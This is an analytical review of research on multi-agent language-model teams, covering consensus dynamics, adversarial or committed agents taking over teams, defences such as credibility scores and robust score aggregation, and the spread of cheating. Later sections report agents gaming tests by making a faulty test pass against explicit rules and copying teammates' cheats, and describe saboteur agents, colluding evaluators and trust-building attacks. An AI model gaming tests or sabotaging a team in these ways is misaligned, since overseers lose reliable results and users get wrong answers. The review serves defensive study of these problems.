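Fixed neighbours can also make consensus possible where it would otherwise fail. Fully connected Llama populations of 1,000 or more never settled on either "young" or "old". On the random regular network, every run reached consensus, typically within 64 to 79 rounds. The more even of the two irregular networks also produced consensus every time, but the other almost never did. When the researchers reshuffled the links, no run reached consensus on either of the networks where every run had succeeded. Agents therefore needed to keep meeting the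 same partners as well as having few links. For "more" and "less", fixed neighbours failed to produce consensus except in a tenth of the runs with 1,000 agents on the random regular network.

The network changed which word populations favoured in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus. In one of them, GPT-4o populations nearly always chose "tall" over "short" when fully connected, but "short" over "tall" on the random regular network.

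Sparse networks also tended to be easier to overturn. With committed agents at random positions, the median tipping point for Phi-4's preferred words was 29% in the fully connected population and 13% on the random regular network. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 12%. One likely reason is that some ordinary agents have more than one committed neighbour by chance. If 12% of a fully connected population is committed, every ordinary agent meets a committed partner in about 12% of its exchanges. If each agent has four fixed neighbours, about 7% of agents have two or more committed neighbours and meet them in at least half of their exchanges. These agents can switch early and then influence others.

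The pattern held in only five of the eight combinations of model and direction of change. QwQ-32B's preferred words were about equally hard to displace in the fully connected population and on the random regular network. Llama's were harder to displace on the random regular network, where the tipping point was 31%, compared with 24% in the fully connected population. A test in which every agent can meet every other may therefore overstate a population's resistance, as Passaro and colleagues warn, but it can also understate it.

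### A study in which connections explained almost nothing

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar examined how language models revise a stated probability. Dhayalkar tested eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each model saw a claim, a record in which it had already given a probability that the claim was true, and a message with another participant's estimate. The claims included facts, common myths and open questions. To avoid the randomness of sampled text, Dhayalkar calculated each new estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to every two-digit answer.

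Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new estimates lay outside the range between the model's first estimate and the other participant's, which could not happen if the models averaged the two. Some of this happened because models change their estimates when asked to reconsider, even without a message from anyone else. After allowing for that, 4% to 38% still fell outside the range. When the two estimates were far apart, models moved away from the other participant's estimate in 5% to 24% of cases.

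Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour. The 27 networks differed in average degree and in algebraic connectivity, which is zero if a network is in separate parts and larger if it is hard to split. Neither measure by itself explained any of the variation in the population's final average. The starting average and the share of committed agents together explained up to 23%, depending on the model. The wording of the messages mattered much more in some cases. With Qwen2.5-3B, rephrasing the same numbers could move the final average by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

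Small biases explain why the starting point and the connections had so little effect. If each round of exchanges raises the average estimate by 0.02, whoever talks to whom, a population that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds on any network. Results were similar in networks of 12 live agents, where changing the network moved a model's final average on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

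The finding that connectivity explained none of the final average is weaker evidence against the classical theory than it seems. Under plain averaging with balanced weights and no committed agents, the average stays the same on any network, and connectivity affects only how fast the agents converge. The stronger evidence is that the models' estimates moved outside their starting range and their average drifted, because neither can happen under those conditions.

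### Fragmentation and the definition of consensus

The committed agents in these simulations always held an estimate of 0.95 and made up at most 10% of the population. Dhayalkar concludes that they fragmented the population rather than persuading it, since the final average moved by at most 0.15. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% in Qwen2.5-3B populations and from 91.4% to 9.9% in Mistral populations.

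A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of the final estimates, a measure of their spread, was below 0.12. Dhayalkar does not say whether this spread includes the committed agents. If it does, a population can fail the test even when all the other agents agree perfectly. With a share f of committed agents at 0.95 and everyone else at c, the standard deviation is

√(f(1 − f)) × |0.95 − c|.

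For f = 0.10 and c = 0.45, it is 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, which is above the limit. Any agreement below 0.55 would count as a failure, as would any below 0.40 with 5% committed agents. Some of the reported fragmentation would then follow from the definition. These populations would have succeeded under the usual condition for agreement, which covers only the honest agents.

The smaller declines in some models fit this explanation. Consensus fell only from 100% to 83.3% with Gemma-3-4B and from 91.4% to 70.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, and populations of both models tended to end well above 0.55. But the definition cannot fully account for Llama's complete loss of consensus, because its populations remained confident in true claims. On the one true claim in the simulation, ordinary agents close to 0.95 would have passed the test if they had agreed with each other. The committed agents must therefore have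 caused some real disagreement, perhaps because in every round some ordinary agents had just heard from a committed agent and others had not. Recalculating the spread among ordinary agents alone would show how much they disagreed.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies asked different questions, and most of their results are compatible.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
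| Task | choose the same word as a partner | estimate the probability that a claim is true |
| Models | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | eight models with up to 9 billion parameters |
| Feature of the network | degrees and the position of committed agents | overall connectivity and average degree |
| Outcome | speed, winning word, tipping point | final average and spread |
| Longest run | 100,000 rounds | 30 rounds |
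| Largest committed share | the whole population | 10% |

Dhayalkar's 10% cap on the share of committed agents could be enough to hide a tipping point. In the naming game, with committed agents placed at random, the median share needed to displace a preferred word was above 10% for every model on every network. Dhayalkar also did not compare positions. Some of the 27 networks had hubs, so the same simulation could test whether committed agents at the hubs move the average further than those elsewhere.

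A third study helps to connect the two. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds, each reading only its neighbours' messages. A separate model scored how favourable each message was. According to the theory of averaging, the time in which disagreement halves should be

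t = ln 2 / (−ln λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the links and the weight each agent gives to its neighbours. For λ = 0.5, disagreement should halve every round, and for λ = 0.9, about every 6.6 rounds. The measured times closely matched this formula.

When Yazici and colleagues used the theory to predict whether agents' final opinions would be for, neutral or against, it was right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. The connections therefore determined how quickly opinions settled, but the final opinions depended largely on the model's bias on the topic. This fits both October studies, since Passaro and colleagues found large effects on speed but rarely on which word won. The theory's good match on speed may depend partly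 on the prompts, which told agents how much weight to give their own opinions. When the prompts left out those weights, the remaining disagreement was twice as large.

Measures such as average degree can also miss important features of a network. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with 16 live agents on eight networks, all with three links per agent. Networks with tight clusters or a few central connectors kept more competing names than the others. When agents remembered ten exchanges, these networks settled faster, after about 190 exchanges compared with 615, but into a more divided state. When agents remembered only two exchanges, these networks settled more slowly, after 926 exchanges compared with 419. Agents that bridged separate parts of a network matched their partners less often than other agents did, because they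 heard different names from each side. None of these agents was committed, so the experiment does not show whether a bridge is also a good position for an attacker.

Position also mattered in simulations by Shymanski and colleagues. Committed agents that stayed in one place needed to make up about 25% of the population, but even slight movement cut this share roughly tenfold. Switching between a grid and a network with some long-range links made little difference. Both networks gave agents about four links on average, so neither had hubs for the committed agents to occupy.

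### Stubbornness and trust

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, under which agents keep giving some weight to their starting opinions, makes it possible to calculate how much a committed agent gains from its position. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, used the following version for language-model teams:

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)].

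Here bᵢ is the agent's current belief and sᵢ is its starting belief. γᵢ measures its stubbornness, αᵢ measures how strongly it holds on to its current belief, and the weights wᵢⱼ measure its trust in each neighbour. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains that if the network is connected and some agents are at least slightly stubborn, each agent settles on its own weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs.

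If all honest agents share the same γ and α, their openness to others comes down to one number,

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α].

Once beliefs stop changing, an honest agent's belief is ψ times what it hears from others plus 1 − ψ times its own starting belief. If honest agents are not stubborn at all, ψ is 1 and a single committed agent eventually brings them all to its own belief, as in plain averaging. The outcome depends on position in the network when honest agents are somewhat stubborn.

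Abedini and colleagues say that an attacker has taken over when its starting belief carries more than half of the weight in the team's final average. In a team of N agents with one attacker, to which each agent that hears it gives trust w, this happens when

- ψ > (N − 2) / [2(N − 1)] for an attacker at the centre of a star, where all other agents are linked only to the centre;
- w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ) in a fully connected team;
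- w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / [2ψ + (N − 2)ψ²] for an attacker at the edge of a star.

The first condition does not include the trust w because the agents at the edge hear nobody else. For a team of six in which agents trust all their neighbours equally, the conditions give the values below. The last column shows results from live teams of six with one attacker promoting a wrong answer.

| Attacker's position | Attacker's weight in the final average when ψ = 0.5 | Takeover when ψ exceeds | Attack success in live teams |
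|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 58% | 0.40 | 65% |
| Fully connected team | 31% | 0.77 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 23% | 0.87 | 24% |

If α is 0.5, honest agents need a stubbornness of at least 0.43 to prevent a takeover from the centre, but only 0.13 in a fully connected team. Adding honest agents also helps less against an attacker at the centre, whose weight approaches ψ as the team grows. In the other two positions, the attacker's weight approaches zero if trust stays equal.

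Abedini and colleagues ran the live teams with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The teams answered commonsense questions and chose software tools for ten rounds. Attack success is the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that the whole team got right without an attacker. It ranged from 24% to 65% across the three positions, even though the adversarial share was the same in each (f = 0.17). The close match with the calculated weights is partly luck, because ψ = 0.5 is only an example and the two columns measure different things. The order of the positions is a better test of the theory, and it matched the prediction.

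When Abedini and colleagues fitted the rule to the agents' stated beliefs, it accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. When they fitted it only to beliefs up to round 7, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last few rounds easier to predict. The prompts also told agents how stubborn and persuasive to be, so the teams were partly built to behave as the rule describes.

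Given these conditions, lowering trust in the attacker may work as a defence. Abedini and colleagues tested agents on ten questions with known answers, then showed each agent a trust score beside every message it received. With GPT-5 mini, this reduced attack success from 19% to 2%, averaged over the three positions. But an attacker that answered the test questions correctly earned a high score and then succeeded 83% of the time, far more often than without scores. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions reduced its success rate to 35%.

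Like plain averaging, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule does not account for a model's own bias. It keeps every belief within the range of the starting beliefs, so it cannot describe the drift that Dhayalkar measured. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) therefore adds a separate bias term. The problem also affects large, recent models. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that opinions change when agents pass them on in words, and that the change differs by model. The GPT-5.4 models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly exaggerated negative ones. These distortions moved the final opinions of stubborn agents much less than those of agents that readily followed others.

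## What adversarial members do to a team's accuracy

On a question with a right answer, an adversary succeeds if it makes the team wrong, whether or not it delays agreement. A simple majority vote gives a baseline for how many adversaries it should take to do this. Suppose seven agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and each adversary always votes for the wrong answer. The team is right if at least four honest agents vote correctly.

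For any odd number of agents N, of which B are adversarial, the majority is right with probability

Σₖ C(N − B, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴮ⁻ᵏ,

where p is the accuracy of one honest agent, C(N − B, k) is the number of ways to choose k honest agents, and k runs from (N + 1)/2 to N − B. With seven agents and p = 0.8, accuracy falls from 96.7% without adversaries to 90.1% with one, 73.7% with two, 41.0% with three and 0% with four. The break-even share, at which the team is no better than one honest agent, therefore lies between one adversary in seven (f = 0.14) and two (f = 0.29).

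In a very large team, chance evens out and the share of right votes is close to (1 − f)p. The majority is right as long as this exceeds one half, so the break-even share approaches

f = 1 − 1/(2p).

This limit on the adversarial share is 17% if honest agents are right 60% of the time, 37.5% if they are right 80% of the time, and 44% if they are right 90% of the time. Enlarging a team while keeping the adversarial share constant raises accuracy if the share is below the limit and lowers it if the share is above. If honest agents are right 80% of the time and two in every seven agents are adversaries, accuracy rises from 73.7% in a team of seven to 83.6% in a team of 21. With three adversaries in every seven agents, it falls from 41.0% to 27.5%.

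### Shared errors and discussion

The honest agents in a team often run the same model, so they may get the same questions wrong. The table shows what happens if all the honest agents give the same answer on some share of the questions, and that shared answer is right 80% of the time.

| Adversaries in a team of seven | Independent errors | Same answer on half the questions | Same answer on every question |
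|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 80% |
| 1 | 90.1% | 85.1% | 80% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 76.9% | 80% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 80% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When honest agents tend to make the same errors, voting improves the team's accuracy less, but two or three adversaries also do less damage to it. If the honest agents always answer alike, voting doesn't improve accuracy at all, and adversaries can't change the result until they are the majority.

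Real teams seem to lie between these extremes. Osimi and Khoriaty gave school science questions to teams of GPT-4o mini agents. One agent was right 90% of the time and a pair 92%. When teams included saboteurs but honest agents outnumbered them by one, accuracy fell by at most six percentage points, which would leave a team at 86%, below the single agent. If errors were independent, a vote by two honest agents and one saboteur would be right only 81% of the time, because both honest agents would have to be right. Shared errors, weak saboteurs, or honest agents correcting each other could explain the smaller loss.

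Discussion changes the baseline because it changes p, the probability that each honest agent is right. Honest agents can raise p by correcting each other, but an adversary can lower it by persuading them of wrong answers. If one adversary in the team of seven lowers the honest agents' accuracy from 80% to 70% this way, the team's accuracy falls to 74.4%, almost as low as it would be with two adversaries that only vote.

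The loss in accuracy can be much larger. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested agents running Llama 3.2 3B on 50 programming problems. An honest agent solved 32% of them before exchanging messages with its team and 16% afterwards.

### One faulty agent in different team structures

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025, first posted August 2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems. The systems had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In some runs, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hidden mistakes. In others, software inserted mistakes into the agent's messages, by default in a fifth of the lines.

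The damage depended on team structure. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other. It fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent oversees others that talk among themselves. Teams without a faulty agent beat a single agent by about five points on average, so losses of 10% or more would probably have cancelled that gain.

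Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. This suggests that having another version to compare matters more than the hierarchy. In the linear teams, only the faulty agent wrote code, so the others had nothing to compare it with. The mix of tasks may also exaggerate the gap between hierarchical teams and the rest. Performance fell by 22.6% in coding, compared with 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. Two of the six systems did only coding, and neither was hierarchical.

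A more capable model made a more damaging saboteur. Rewriting one agent's instructions lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 teams by 11.4 points and of GPT-4o teams by 18.2, even though the GPT-4o saboteur's teammates were more capable too. According to Huang and colleagues, the GPT-3.5 saboteurs gradually lost track of their instructions and began to correct their own errors when other agents asked them to.

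### More agents and more rounds

Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, had one or two adversaries argue for a wrong answer against one to five honest agents. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the 100 questions covered general knowledge, medicine and common sense. The table gives the change in accuracy from the first round to the third, in percentage points.

| Model | 1 adversary, 1 honest (f = 0.50) | 1 adversary, 2 honest (f = 0.33) | 2 adversaries, 4 honest (f = 0.33) | 1 adversary, 5 honest (f = 0.17) |
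|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −58 | −45 | −42 | −17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −52 | −32 | −22 | −8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −58 | −31 | −20 | −6 |
| QwQ-32B | −14 | −5 | −14 | −5 |

Adding honest agents generally reduced the damage from a fixed number of adversaries. The two middle columns show the effect of team size when the adversarial share stays at one third. Three of the four models lost less accuracy in a team of six than in a team of three, as the voting calculation predicts for accurate agents. QwQ-32B lost more, perhaps because it had resisted a single adversary so well that a second made a real difference.

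Zhang and colleagues found that the honest agents' first answers were usually alike, and that agents changed their answers less often in larger groups. In one case, an adversary misled an honest agent, which then looked at the other answers and returned to the majority view. Such conformity protects a team only while most agents are right.

More rounds did not improve accuracy. It usually fell most in the first exchange. In the second, it fell again in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and team and stayed the same in the other. Each extra round gives an adversary another chance to read the honest agents' answers and reply to them.

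Teams were most vulnerable when agents spoke in turn from the start, so that later speakers had already heard the adversary. They resisted best when all agents answered at once and then saw only the previous round's answers. The adversary did less damage when Zhang and colleagues held it back until the honest agents had agreed. GPT-4.1 mini teams also resisted adversaries better on questions they could answer from memory than on questions about a long text.

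### One deciding agent and its advisers

In many teams, one agent hears the others and then decides. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) had a leader calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from one adviser. The calculation needs a friction factor, which for smooth flow is 64 divided by the Reynolds number. The adviser insisted on 25 instead of 64, which changes the answer from 0.32 to 0.125 pascals.

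A leader running GPT-4o mini accepted the wrong value in all of the trials without a warning about misleading advice in its instructions, and in 43% of them with one. When all the advisers were honest, however, the warned leader kept looking for a saboteur and more often reached no decision. Warnings also slowed agreement in Berdoz and colleagues' teams without adversaries.

Leaders running GPT-4o or o3-mini never accepted the wrong value, but GPT-4o still gave the right answer only 62% of the time. A leader can therefore reject a particular false claim and still answer incorrectly.

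Wiesmeier and colleagues also found that the first adviser to speak had the most influence. When an honest adviser spoke before a misleading one, the leader was never misled. When the misleading adviser spoke first, the leader was misled in 30% of trials according to one comparison in the paper and 47% according to another. Adding advisers had no consistent effect. Two misleading advisers did less damage than one, possibly because they supported each other too obviously.

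*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) reports far worse results for a medical team. Four assistants recommended the same wrong drug to a "doctor" agent running Llama 3.3 70B. The doctor gave harmful answers to 98% of 50 questions, both when instructed to respect the majority and when instructed to reason independently. A third version of the doctor failed every time, but only because a script made it accept any recommendation that more than three assistants agreed on.

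These figures are weak evidence of how much damage the assistants did. Bashir and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the reference as harmful, even if only the dose differed, and did not measure how often the doctor matched the reference without adversaries. In their smaller trials, the independent doctor failed with only two assistants, while the one told to respect the majority did not. A doctor that often names the right drug with a slightly different dose could produce that result, which is hard to explain by pressure from the assistants.

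Ko and colleagues studied a deciding agent with five peers, and recorded its accuracy alone and with every possible number of adversaries among those peers. These results are for ten-option science, mathematics and engineering questions, with all agents running the same model.

| Adversaries among five peers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 46.8% | 54.1% | 37.3% |
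| 0 | 53.8% | 58.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 57.7% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 54.3% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 36.2% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 23.3% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained more from honest peers on this task than on most of the others. With two adversaries in the team of six, they were still slightly more accurate than they were alone. Gemma 3 12B gained less than one point from honest peers, and with two adversaries it was less accurate than it was alone.

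With two adversaries among its five peers, GPT-4o was right 47.8% of the time. Both adversaries argued for the same wrong option, so all three honest peers would have to be right to outvote them. If the honest peers' errors were independent, a vote of the five would be right at most 28% of the time, even with ties broken at random. GPT-4o did better either because it relied on its own knowledge or because its honest copies usually agreed with each other.

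Reasoning before answering did not remove the effect. Ko and colleagues tested o4-mini, a reasoning model, on questions about people of different ethnic groups. When the text did not contain the answer, so the agent should have said so, its accuracy fell from 99% with no adversaries to 67% with three and 28% with five. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy fell only to 88% with three and 72% with five, so evidence that an agent can check for itself gives it some protection against a united majority.

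Adversaries are also more effective when they coordinate. *GroupGuard* (2026) contrasts two adversaries that stage a false consensus with two that make unrelated arguments, which an honest agent can refute one by one. The paper also describes adversaries acting together to suppress a particular agent or exclude it from the group.

### Why an argument can do more harm than a vote

An adversary has only one vote, but its argument can change the votes of several honest agents. Ko and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the number of adversaries fixed and changing what they wrote. One yes-or-no task was to decide whether a user's request needed an external tool. A deciding agent running Qwen2.5 7B was right 46% of the time against three adversaries running the same model and 28% of the time against three running the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A deciding agent running the 14B model was right 39%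 of the time against the 7B adversaries and 9% of the time against the 14B adversaries.

A single adversary could gain influence by writing more. When it expanded its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, a Qwen2.5 14B agent's accuracy fell by about ten points on questions whose answer was in the text. In one case, a Qwen2.5 7B agent rejected the correct answer of four peers because one adversary running the larger model argued better. Appeals to expertise or logic also swayed the 14B agent on the knowledge questions but had little effect on the 7B agent.

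Believable errors spread more easily than obvious ones. When the adviser in the engineering study used the formula for a beam of the wrong shape, the leader was misled less than 10% of the time. It was misled much more often when the adviser used the right shape but swapped the direction in which the beam bends. When the adviser got a simple division wrong, the leader accepted the result half the time, usually because it attributed the difference to rounding.

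Leaders may resist bad advice better if they solve the problem before listening to it. When Wiesmeier and colleagues dropped the instruction to be concise, leaders rejected the bad advice in as many as 87% of trials, compared with 47% before. Their explanation is that leaders that write at greater length are more likely to work out their own solution first.

### Reviewers and challengers

Huang and colleagues tried two repairs. The Challenger changes every agent's instructions so that agents can question the messages they receive. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads and corrects messages between the others. Together, they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the linear and flat systems that had declined most.

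A reviewer helps only if it can recognise the error, and one that runs the same model as the workers may share their mistakes. If the reviewer can correct every message, an adversary in that role has more power than any worker.

The test in the medical study hid the first problem. Bashir and colleagues added a verifier that checked each prescription, and accuracy rose to 100%. But they had given the verifier the correct answers, so any working comparison would have scored 100%. A real verifier would have to find the right guideline and apply it to the patient.

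Agents can also reflect on their own earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo agents do this, which made the teams harder to mislead on average. Some agents noticed that an adversary had influenced them and changed back. But reflection can also make an agent keep an answer that was wrong from the start.

### Credibility scores

Another fix, which could improve accuracy substantially, is to give less weight to agents that have done badly before. If the team of seven in the voting example could identify and ignore its adversaries, it would be right 94% of the time with two adversaries and 90% with four.

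Ebrahimi and colleagues give each agent a credibility score that starts at, for example, 0.5. After each question, the team receives a reward r between −1 and 1 for the quality of its answer, and each agent's score changes according to

new score = old score × (1 + η × c × r),

where c is the agent's contribution to the answer and η sets how fast scores change. Suppose that η = 0.2 and the team gives a completely wrong answer (r = −1). An agent with a contribution of 0.6 drops from 0.5 to 0.44, while one with a contribution of 0.1 drops only to 0.49. If the agents do not talk to each other, the system can calculate c by comparing the rewards that different subsets of their answers would earn. Otherwise, a separate language model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution.

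This method can work even when most agents are adversarial, because the reward comes from outside the team. In teams of five small models, accuracy on university-style mathematics and statistics questions stayed near 31% with one to four adversaries, while the methods without scores never exceeded 24%. That stability is impressive, but 31% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions.

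Ebrahimi and colleagues found several conditions under which the scores failed:

- The judge was too weak. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5 agents on school mathematics by 54%.
- The judge could not assess the task. On the programming problems, teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, no better than an honest agent after the discussion and at most half as many as it solved before.
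- The reasoning was long and hard to credit to individual agents. On school mathematics, a plain majority vote did better than the scores, although three of the five agents were adversarial.

The last result was possible only because some of the adversaries eventually gave the right answer, either to hide their role or because honest agents had persuaded them. In the voting example, adversaries always vote for the wrong answer. More disciplined adversaries would defeat the majority vote, and might defeat the scores too. An adversary can build credibility with good answers and then use it on a question that matters, as the attackers in Abedini and colleagues' experiment did with trust scores.

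If the judge is good enough to make the scores reliable, it may also be good enough to answer the questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might then work better than using a team.

### Scoring by several evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes a system in which worker agents answer without seeing each other's answers, so a faulty worker cannot persuade the others. Several evaluators, rather than one judge, then score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines these scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them, and picks the answer with the best combined score.

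On 100 difficult questions, this method chose a correct answer 71 times. Voting on a leader's proposal gave 64 or 50 correct answers, depending on the majority required, but both figures assume that the leader always proposed the weakest answer that could still win the vote.

In one worked example, eight honest evaluators scored answers alongside a growing number of colluding ones, which gave full marks to a saboteur's answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six colluders but chose the saboteur's with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority.

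This is probably because each evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with the same force, regardless of distance. Seven colluders with identical scores pull with a combined force of seven, but eight honest evaluators pull with a force of eight only if they all pull in the same direction. If the honest scores differ enough to reduce their combined pull to seven or less, the geometric median lands exactly on the colluders' scores. An honest majority is therefore enough only if its members roughly agree.

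A simpler rule, taking the ordinary median of the evaluators' total scores for each answer, would have withstood the seventh colluder. As long as most evaluators are honest, that median always equals an honest score or lies between two of them. With the published scores, the median is 39 out of 100 for the saboteur's answer and 66 for each of the two best answers, both of which are correct.

No way of combining scores can correct a mistake that most honest evaluators make. The honest evaluators in this example ran models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, that were much stronger than the workers' models, yet they ranked one wrong answer above two right ones. The saboteur's answer was easy to spot because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* notes that a better-disguised answer would be harder to reject if honest evaluators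 disagreed about it.

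## How errors spread or get corrected inside a team

The voting calculations treat the number of faulty agents as fixed, but in a working team it can change from round to round. An honest agent that reads a colleague's faulty work may copy it, ignore it or correct it. An agent that copies a factual mistake in good faith is still honest but now wrong, while one that copies a forbidden shortcut becomes faulty itself. A team of twenty that starts with one faulty member can therefore end up with none or with nearly twenty.

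### When a fault grows and when it dies out

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe this process with a formula from the study of epidemics. Suppose that a faulty agent passes its work to d colleagues before someone corrects or isolates it, and that each of them adopts the fault with probability q. On average, it then creates

R = d × q

new faulty agents. If R is below 1, each generation of faulty agents is smaller than the last, and one initial fault leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) faulty agents in total, including the first. If R is above 1, the fault can spread through much of the team.

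For example, if three colleagues see the fault and each has a 20% chance of adopting it, R is 0.6 and the fault affects 2.5 agents on average. If the chance is 40%, R is 1.2 and the fault can keep spreading. Correcting faulty agents twice as fast halves d, which brings R back to 0.6.

Even at R = 1.2, a fault that starts with one agent has a 56% chance of dying out, if each faulty agent reaches exactly three new colleagues and those colleagues decide independently. If five agents start with the fault, the chance falls to 5%. The number of agents that start with the fault therefore affects whether it keeps spreading, but how far it spreads depends on R and on how many unaffected agents remain.

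Wu and colleagues did not measure R for a whole team. Other studies have measured parts of it, mainly the chance of adoption.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

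In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of these agents cheated when working alone, but 33% cheated in the first round in teams, when the record was still empty and no agent had seen another's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

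Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, most agents cheated. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats they could see.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. R therefore overstates the spread when several faulty agents reach the same colleague, because the second and third add little.

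Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing no cheats in 84 cases is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.6%. Even at that rate, a cheat would have to reach about 28 colleagues before it led to more than one new cheat on average (R above 1).

Cheating also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the carry-over, which depended on the conversation history.

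### Rejection labels and warnings

An accepted cheat may spread because it shows agents how to pass a test that every correct program fails, or because the label suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its description in the record. With gpt-5.6-luna, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. This fell to 68% when the record included a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Permission clearly matters, but most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass the test.

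In another experiment, an AI reviewer decided which submissions to accept. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. Some of these agents might have cheated anyway. The experiment had no comparison group that saw no cheats, and in Vaid's other experiments with the same model, such groups cheated at rates from zero to 44%.

Warnings worked better. In one experiment, agents saw an unlabelled record of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two such warnings. If every cheat was a copy and six colleagues saw each one, R (the average number of new cheats each cheat leads to) would be 4.6 with no warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two. One warning would then be barely enough to stop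 the spread, which requires an R below 1.

A warning did much less when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning's location may also matter. A note above an honest agent's code in the record barely reduced copying, from 81 to 78 of 84 agents, while a chat warning in another experiment cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84. But the cheat was labelled as accepted in the first experiment and unlabelled in the second, so the label could explain much of the difference.

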